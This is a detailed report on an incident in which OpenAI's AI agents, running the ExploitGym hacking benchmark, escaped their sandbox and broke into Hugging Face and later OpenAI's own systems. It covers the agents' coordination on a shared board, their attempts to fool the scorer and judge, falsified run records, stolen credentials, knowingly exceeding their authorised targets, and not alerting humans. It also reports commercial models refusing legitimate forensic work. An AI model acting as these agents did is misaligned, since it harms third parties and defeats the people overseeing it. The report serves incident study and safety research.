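# The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents and its effect on US policy

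## What was being tested, and why the test involved hacking

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical services to report AI-powered cyberattacks. A Reuters story on the meeting, published in The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), said the administration was under growing pressure over hacks that no human had authorized, and gave the July attack as its first example.

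An AI agent is a language model set up to act by itself over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs the command on a computer, the output goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or time runs out. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was run on a set of hacking tasks, its successful attempts took about 50 minutes and 257 calls to the model on average. Developers normally confine an agent under test to a test environment, or sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to keep the agent from reaching the internet or other systems.

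Developers use Hugging Face to publish and download trained models and the datasets used to train and test them. The platform also runs small web applications called Spaces, and the company publishes software packages that other people build on. A tampered model or package could spread to anyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with models, datasets, Spaces or packages, though the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials (passwords, tokens or keys that give access to an account or system). OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Researchers also keep benchmark material on the platform, some of it private, and the agents guessed that they did.

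A cyber evaluation is a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Defenders need that skill to work out which flaws to fix first, and attackers need it to get in. A developer wants to know how much of it a model has before selling access, because the answer determines how heavily to guard the product. OpenAI grades its models under a scheme it calls the Preparedness Framework, and gave the relevant definitions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is "Critical" if it can, with no human help, build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. (A zero-day is a security flaw unknown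 to the maker of the software, for which no fix exists yet.)

Such results do affect releases. Anthropic, a rival developer, withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in the spring of 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, after consulting the US government. SecurityWeek linked that arrangement to a recent executive order that lets the government assess the national security risks of advanced models. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The US government was therefore already interested in what these models could do before the attack on Hugging Face.

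### ExploitGym

In July, OpenAI was running a new hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It was one of the harder replacements for older tests that were no longer useful for comparing strong models. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so even a large difference in ability would barely affect the results. Academics at Arizona State University, UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara designed ExploitGym with colleagues at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who are also among the paper's authors, commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped with some of the runs.

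ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw that the software's maintainers have since patched. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects. Another 185 involve V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The agent receives the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, often only crashing the program. It must use these to build an exploit, an attack that makes the target run code with privileges the attacker should not have. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Willison (2026) emphasized the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them, because a model that can exploit flaws is far more dangerous than one that can only find them.

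To prove it broke in, the agent must retrieve a flag, a freshly generated string stored on the target where only an intruder could read it. To pass, it must also satisfy the judge, a second AI agent that reviews the record of the run to decide whether the attacker used the assigned flaw or got in some other way. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56. The scorer is the automatic program that decides whether an agent has passed.

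With two hours per task and the target's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 120 and GPT-5.4 passed 54. No other model passed more than 15. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had passed, Mythos Preview still passed 45 and GPT-5.5 still passed 21. These scores are from May 2026 and are out of date. By 9 July, OpenAI was reporting that its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5.

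The gap between flags and passes is more directly relevant to what happened in July. Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 flags by a route other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 that way. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for entirely new ways in. Wang and colleagues rightly treated this as a sign of capability, but it also shows that agents sometimes keep going when they find the intended route closed.

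Some of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. Wang and colleagues warned that some of the flaws might not be exploitable, since they had no complete set of working exploits to check against. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks over many attempts, though some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Still, the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July usually had impossible tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

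Part of OpenAI's set-up remains unclear. OpenAI's system card of 9 July described ExploitGym as having 869 tasks and said that a pass required the judge's approval. But Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's configuration ran no judge, and OpenAI's August report counts 898 tasks. Perhaps the company used one set-up for its published scores and another for the July runs. Either way, the agents had read the paper and believed that a judge would examine their work, and they put a great deal of effort into trying to fool it.

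### Testing with the safeguards off

Commercial models are trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor the traffic and block what looks like an attack. These protections get in the way of a test of raw ability. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past looking around. Such a result shows how the filters perform but not what the model could do for a customer who found a way past them, which a developer has to know to judge how strong the filters need to be.

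Testers therefore remove the filters. Wang and colleagues worked under special programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that disable the filters for approved security research. The programmes do not undo refusals learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times. The security firm Irregular also tested Sol in a setting meant to draw out its full capability (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). So OpenAI was following common practice when it ran its July evaluation without production classifiers and with "reduced cyber refusals" (OpenAI, 2026).

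The practice makes sense, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on isolating the agent. If an agent is good at breaking into computers, has been told to break into one, and has had its usual safeguards relaxed, it is safe to run only if it cannot reach anyone else's machines.

OpenAI's agents worked in containers, sealed-off compartments of a larger computer, with no direct connection to the internet. They still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores copies of public software packages. Wang and colleagues had made a similar exception in their own experiments, using a gateway that allowed requests only to a short list of package sites, partly to stop agents from looking up answers on the web. OpenAI's agents found zero-days in Artifactory, used them to reach the internet, and collected Hugging Face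 users' credentials that had been publicly exposed there.

After the attack, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the missing safeguards had mattered. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall below one percent of its earlier level when they ran inside Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding tool, with the standing instructions that customers' agents receive. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding because it reassures customers, but it also suggests that the missing safeguards could have made the attack much less likely. OpenAI had to turn off the classifiers to have anything to measure. It is much less clear that an instruction to stay within bounds would have spoiled the test, and monitoring the agents without intervening would not have changed any score. OpenAI had such monitoring before July, but focused it much more on staff using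 models to write code than on research runs like these.

### The two models

Two OpenAI models powered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The one behind most of the activity was an internal research model with no public name, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described it as a "pre-release model", which suggested that it would be released. A week later OpenAI clarified that it was a prototype and "never intended for public release". The usual case for cyber evaluations, that a developer should know what a model can do before the public gets it, doesn't fit such a model well. OpenAI also tests models meant only for internal use, and the most serious known failure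 of a cyber evaluation involved one of them.

The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of a family of three models that OpenAI also sold to the public. The agents in the July runs used a test configuration of Sol, without the classifiers that paying customers get. OpenAI rated Sol "High" but below "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped assess the model, found that Sol could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded from this that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if it already had a foothold and someone directed it to attack.

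In the system card, OpenAI also wrote that Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Two days after OpenAI published that statement, agents, including at least one Sol agent, were running commands on Hugging Face's production servers. This does not quite refute the statement, because the research model found most of the route into the servers and the Sol agent repeated an exploit that another agent had already worked out. But OpenAI had assessed Sol working alone or under supervision, and in July it was one of many agents that shared what they learned.

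### Main events, May to November 2026

Most of the dates up to 20 July come from the event table in OpenAI's technical report.

- 11 May: Wang and colleagues published the ExploitGym paper.
- 26 May: Agents in OpenAI's research systems first used Artifactory to reach the internet.
- 26 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory.
- 8 July: In a new round of runs, agents reached the internet again and set up an improvised message board.
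- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI made its role public.
- Late July: Hugging Face released a 23-page account of the attack, which Fortune (2026) called "outrageous" reading.
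- 26 August: Wijk and colleagues published their independent investigation.
- 4 October: President Trump announced the AI task force.
- 12 November: The task force discussed the reporting of AI-powered cyberattacks.

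## How the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after an outage of its Artifactory server had interrupted them. It launched tens of thousands of agents with widely varying budgets, and many ran for days. Each was supposed to work alone, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them made contact with each other between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

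Most of the evidence about what the agents were trying to do comes from their chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. Here, an agent "believed" or "wanted" something if it wrote so in its notes. The notes are a good guide to why an agent took its next step, though they may leave things out.

### Stuck agents find one another

Each agent began with a container, a program to attack, and access to Artifactory for installing software. Under its instructions, it had to use one particular flaw and would fail if it got in any other way. Many agents could not make that flaw work, but they rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such tasks as lacking "a safe exit". The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed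 to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent looking for a way around its task could see which packages other agents were fetching. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, noticed that it could also create folders on the server. Some hours later it concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded whatever the flaw produced. It then created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents had started a smaller exchange about five hours earlier, but this one grew into the main message board. One agent wrote in its notes, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours of PHASEONE10841's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

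The separation between agents failed. OpenAI had put them in separate containers but connected the containers to a server where any agent could leave something for the others to find. The minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to do this, so the agents didn't have to break into anything.

Less than an hour after the first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flags from published information, without attacking the target. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could now produce a correct flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass because OpenAI's set-up had no judge. But they still believed that a judge would check how they had captured the flag. They worried that the judge might find the calculated flag in the record of their run, and one agent that had seen it called itself "poisoned". Most of what the agents did over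 the next four days makes little sense without this mistaken belief.

### How the group worked

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget found the board. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked them to withhold the rest of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and PHASEONE[big] then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

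At first, most of this work was unrelated to Hugging Face. Some agents tried to swap the program they had to attack for an easier version, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, and some succeeded in small tests.

Several of these projects depended on volunteers. An agent near the end of its budget might run an experiment likely to ruin its own attempt, so that the others could learn from the result. Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated, usually by arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing left to lose. This helped the group get further. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would not have got as far, even with a very long run.

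The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agents could coordinate, but less smoothly than the word "swarm", which some of them used for themselves, might suggest.

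### From the sandbox to the internet

Unlike the agents, the Artifactory server could connect to the internet. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, before the main message board existed, agents got the server to fetch a page from a public bug tracker. This gave them back a little of the access that agents had found in May.

The next day, according to OpenAI, two agents running the research model separately gained full control of the virtual machine (the simulated computer) that surrounded their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a server that OpenAI allowed to make connections on the agents' behalf. OpenAI had not secured that server as strongly as it had blocked direct connections.

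This indirect connection was awkward to use, but on 9 July the agents found an application on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers was using it to run CyberGym, a hacking benchmark related to ExploitGym. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent that got in looked for a solution to its task and found nothing useful. But it now had a machine outside OpenAI with ordinary internet access, which the agents used as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

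The agents also used other people's accounts. OpenAI counted four in connection with the Hugging Face attack, each on a different service, and the agents got into all of them with credentials that were already publicly exposed. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read what was in the other two.

### Credentials in a public dataset

Early on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 had noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another company's model attempting CyberGym tasks. The owner approved access requests by hand. The agent suggested on the board that somebody might have Hugging Face credentials, and several agents searched for them.

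At about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. OpenAI counts 14 that worked, all of which allowed uploading as well as reading. Wijk and colleagues mention only two, perhaps because they were describing the first ones the agent tested. The agent posted the credentials to the board, where agents in other runs could use them.

For the rest of that day the agents did not get into Hugging Face's own systems. They tried to open accounts and asked dataset owners for access, which a few granted. Hugging Face rejected some of their attempts as bot traffic because the requests came from an OpenAI server. The leaked credentials, which users had published themselves, gave the agents roughly the access of a real customer. Hugging Face's defences against outsiders had not otherwise failed, but its servers would now accept and process files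 from the agents as if those users had sent them.

### Into Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 38148c exploited a previously unknown flaw in that process to make a Hugging Face server return internal information, including production credentials, which give access to the systems running the live service. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board.

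Before the discovery, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in attacking Hugging Face. The share then rose to more than 90%, as hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Many agents arrived on the board after the attack had begun and took part almost at once.

At about 16:00 the same day, an agent called JAN183411 used a second flaw to run its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Until then the agents had only been able to extract information from the company's machines. JAN183411 became a coordinator of the attack, telling other agents which parts to work on and when to wait. By that afternoon roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face.

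Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that AI platforms are especially exposed in the systems they use to process data. Such a platform has to open files from strangers, which is hard to do safely. The more avoidable weakness was that a server used only to prepare datasets held credentials the agents could use elsewhere.

### Wider access, and the end of the attack

The agents collected more credentials from each server they controlled and tried them on other systems. Late on 11 July they gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. Around midnight they got into a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. OpenAI calls their access equivalent to an administrator's but describes it as read-only in one part of its report, so they may have been able to view the cluster more freely than they could change it. They did change other connected clusters by starting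 their own programs there, at least one of which had access to the machine it ran on. All this happened less than 13 hours after the first command on a single server.

By the evening of 11 July the agents already held credentials for cloud accounts, the company's messaging system and its private network, and the next day they obtained credentials for its databases. Late on 12 July they used the private-network credential to connect the machine on Modal to Hugging Face's network. The protection around the company's source code relied on keeping outsiders off that network, so a valid credential was enough to get past it. The agents downloaded code, and on 13 July one of them altered a private code repository and submitted a draft change, which nobody merged into the product.

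By then most of the attackers had stopped. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same moment. The agents had not been discussing a common deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think they were shut down by an outside process, which the researchers haven't identified. PHASEONE[big] had also stopped pursuing Hugging Face, after agents it sent to look for a connection between the company's machines and the programs the agents had to attack found none. A smaller group carried on until Hugging Face locked it out on 13 July. Some of those agents treated the sudden loss of access as a technical fault and waited.

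### The damage

By OpenAI's final count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July. Its account of them, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attacker as a single agent, but OpenAI's records show that there were hundreds.

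The agents took much less from customers than they could reach. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym. One private CyberGym file was 731 megabytes. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on anything else its users publish or download, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its own customers' data.

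These findings mean that people who downloaded a model from Hugging Face that week did not receive a tampered one. Hugging Face's security is a greater concern, since the agents held credentials for databases and internal messages. They seem to have left most of that material alone because it had no bearing on a benchmark. An attacker who wanted customer data could have done much more harm with the same access.

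### Which model did what

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running the research model found the leaked credentials, worked out how to get into Hugging Face's servers, set up the channel for controlling them, and carried out the main break-in.

Sol agents mostly reused what the others had found. One checked leaked credentials and created a repository on the platform. Another repeated the exploit on a different production server and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

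There is some evidence that Sol was better behaved than the research model. In the records that Wijk and colleagues used, their search linked 1,196 agents to the board, and 122 of them, about 10%, ran on Sol. That is twice Sol's share of the attackers. On those figures, around three in ten of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with around six in ten of the research model's. But this is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and it doesn't account for differences in the agents' tasks, budgets or starting times.

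The models' training may explain some of the difference. During part of the research model's training, an earlier message board and an unintended route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding system had become more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. A model trained on enough cases like that could easily learn that getting around a block is part of the task.

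### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions, and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Hugging Face also came to believe from its own logs that the agents were trying to steal the answers instead of solving the test themselves.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July, and had AI agents sort the reasons in their notes. An agent could have several reasons:

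- 97 were interested in the scorer, for instance in seeing its source code.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or equipment that the group could share.
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up.
- 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group.

The same analysis assigned each agent one main reason, which was learning about the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail, and they point out that the two motives are hard to separate. Records of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had treated it.

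Still, their account fits the rest of the evidence better. According to OpenAI's later description, most of the agents already had a correct flag. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way to satisfy the judge. OpenAI had moved towards this view by 26 August, when it wrote that reasoning about the scorer had kept many agents attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag. Its technical report of the same day nevertheless describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. That is partly right, since many agents hoped to find some, but it leaves out the more common motive.

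"Hyperfocused" is harder to defend, because many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help with their own task. JAN183411 thought that old records might contain something new and that it had budget to spare for helping the others. One agent noted that the group had "diverged" from the original exercise. OpenAI itself concluded that some agents had stopped asking what would help them pass and started collecting access and information for the group. The agents started because of the benchmark, but by 11 July many were pursuing a goal they had picked up from other agents.

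None of it improved their scores, since there was no judge to get past. A plain description of the real scoring rules might well have ended the search early, but it would also have told the agents that they could cheat by submitting a calculated flag.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

News reports quickly settled on the word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain it. The experts quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about whether it fitted. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it did not, because the agent had done what it was asked, though it had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant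 behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

Both were speaking the day after OpenAI's first statement, five weeks before the detailed findings came out. Those findings count against part of Woodward's description. OpenAI had asked each agent to attack one program through one flaw, and the agents understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 records for signs that agents knew this, so they can't say exactly how common it was, but they found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate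 part of its task.

Some agents refused to take part in certain actions. One saw that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. An agent that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines chose not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. It is strange that agents objected to an email while they were breaking into a company. But the refusals show that at least some of them could recognise a limit and act on it, which makes it harder to excuse the rest as tools that followed an instruction too literally.

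Some evidence still supports Woodward's side of the argument. The agents' notes give little sign of hostility to Hugging Face or OpenAI, or of any ambition beyond beating the benchmark and helping the group do so. The agents often worked out how to get past automatic security checks, but wrote very little about hiding from people. They may also have been confused about whom to obey. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and some seem to have treated messages on the board as authoritative. One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as the authorisation it needed.

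"Rogue" is accurate if it means that the agents knowingly went beyond what they had permission to do, but misleading if it suggests that they had turned against their makers. "Breakout" is a more neutral word for an AI agent leaving its test environment or entering other people's systems without human authorisation, because it doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking.

The agents did not alert anyone. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the roughly 1,300 records they had and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell.

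## How the attack was detected, traced to OpenAI and made public

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. Its staff had already seen parts of the same behaviour several times. In May they saw agents exchanging notes. In June they received an alert about agents scanning the network, but let the tests continue. In early July they found that agents had taken over the Artifactory server, and paused the tests for about two days.

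### The warnings in May

The behaviour began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent was assigned on 8 May to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make the Artifactory server fetch the documents, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own.

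On 26 May, agents got through Artifactory to the internet, partly using what they had read in these notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not name the team in its August accounts or explain what the team did next.

Agents were also using other people's Hugging Face accounts that month. On 13 May, an agent looking for the protein file tried a user's access token it had found exposed on the internet. On 26 May, agents in a different research project found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. There they built a small web application that passed their requests on to the rest of the internet. They first used it to search Google for a file they had failed to download.

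The May activity seems to have gone further than OpenAI described. In September, Reuters reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs of probing almost two months before the attack (republished in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). He found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but it had disclosed only the use of a token to look for a file, not the probing.

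Both OpenAI and the researchers said they found no evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI had earlier said the same of the activity on 26 May. So there is no reason to think that the agents spent two months preparing one operation. A looser connection is possible, because OpenAI was training the research model in the same period and the model may have learned some of its behaviour then. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing a "clear warning sign". That seems fair, because agents in May were already combining exposed credentials with strange files, which is how they got into Hugging Face in July.

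### The June alert and the July outage

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

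This was the best chance to prevent the attack. The alert had worked, and the responders correctly identified most of what was wrong. They may have considered the scanning normal for a hacking test, since the agents were supposed to attack something, but OpenAI has not explained the decision. By 29 June the agents were running their own programs on the server.

The agents overloaded the server until it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with repositories and plug-ins that the agents had installed. This time OpenAI quickly took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and blocked the routes the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, and on 7 July it restarted the cyber evaluations.

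OpenAI had fixed a set of software flaws without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Another succeeded shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server had come online.

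OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Should" is more accurate for 27 June. It is less certain that acting in May would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI might have made a fix as narrow as the one it made in July.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. It uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise in its security data, and a combination of signals pointed to an intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". The agents had extracted the first production credentials early on the previous Saturday, and Hugging Face locked out the last agents on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder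 within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the stolen credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* says people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had been alerted. The FBI declined to comment to Fortune.

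### Why commercial models refused to help

The attacking agents had left a record of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The requests had to include the attacker's commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them.

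Someone investigating an attack and someone planning one may submit the same code, and such a filter cannot reliably tell them apart. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Its later technical timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) in Fortune.

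Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the original developer's filters. The analysis then took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also did not have to send stolen credentials to another company during the incident.

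On 16 July, Hugging Face assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. In fact, OpenAI had turned the filters off itself to run the test, so for several days the agents attacking Hugging Face faced fewer restrictions than the people investigating them.

Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said it was not arguing against safety measures. This is sensible advice for companies with the staff and hardware to follow it, but a small firm may have neither. Developers can also give approved defenders less restricted access to their models, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack. But approval takes time, so such programmes mostly help organisations that join before they are attacked.

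### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer. It had read the disclosure and wanted to know whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some had found signing keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to create new administrator credentials. Others used a recently published Linux flaw to take control of the machine running their test environment. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

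Much of the attack happened after the alert. According to the event table in OpenAI's report, the agents were reading the secrets at 14:43, gained full control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, an agent solved its task in the way OpenAI intended. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

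The attack on OpenAI's systems led OpenAI to evidence of the break-in at Hugging Face, though it played no part in that break-in. Responders examined an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that somebody had already revoked the credentials.

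OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if its agents had left its own network alone. Hugging Face had the server's name in its evidence, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself, but when it wrote its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: OpenAI staff see agents using the message board and the internet | 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |
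| 27 June: Security tool raises the first alert | 11 July: Agents break into Hugging Face | 14 |
| 11 July: Agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI identifies the agents as its own | 9 |
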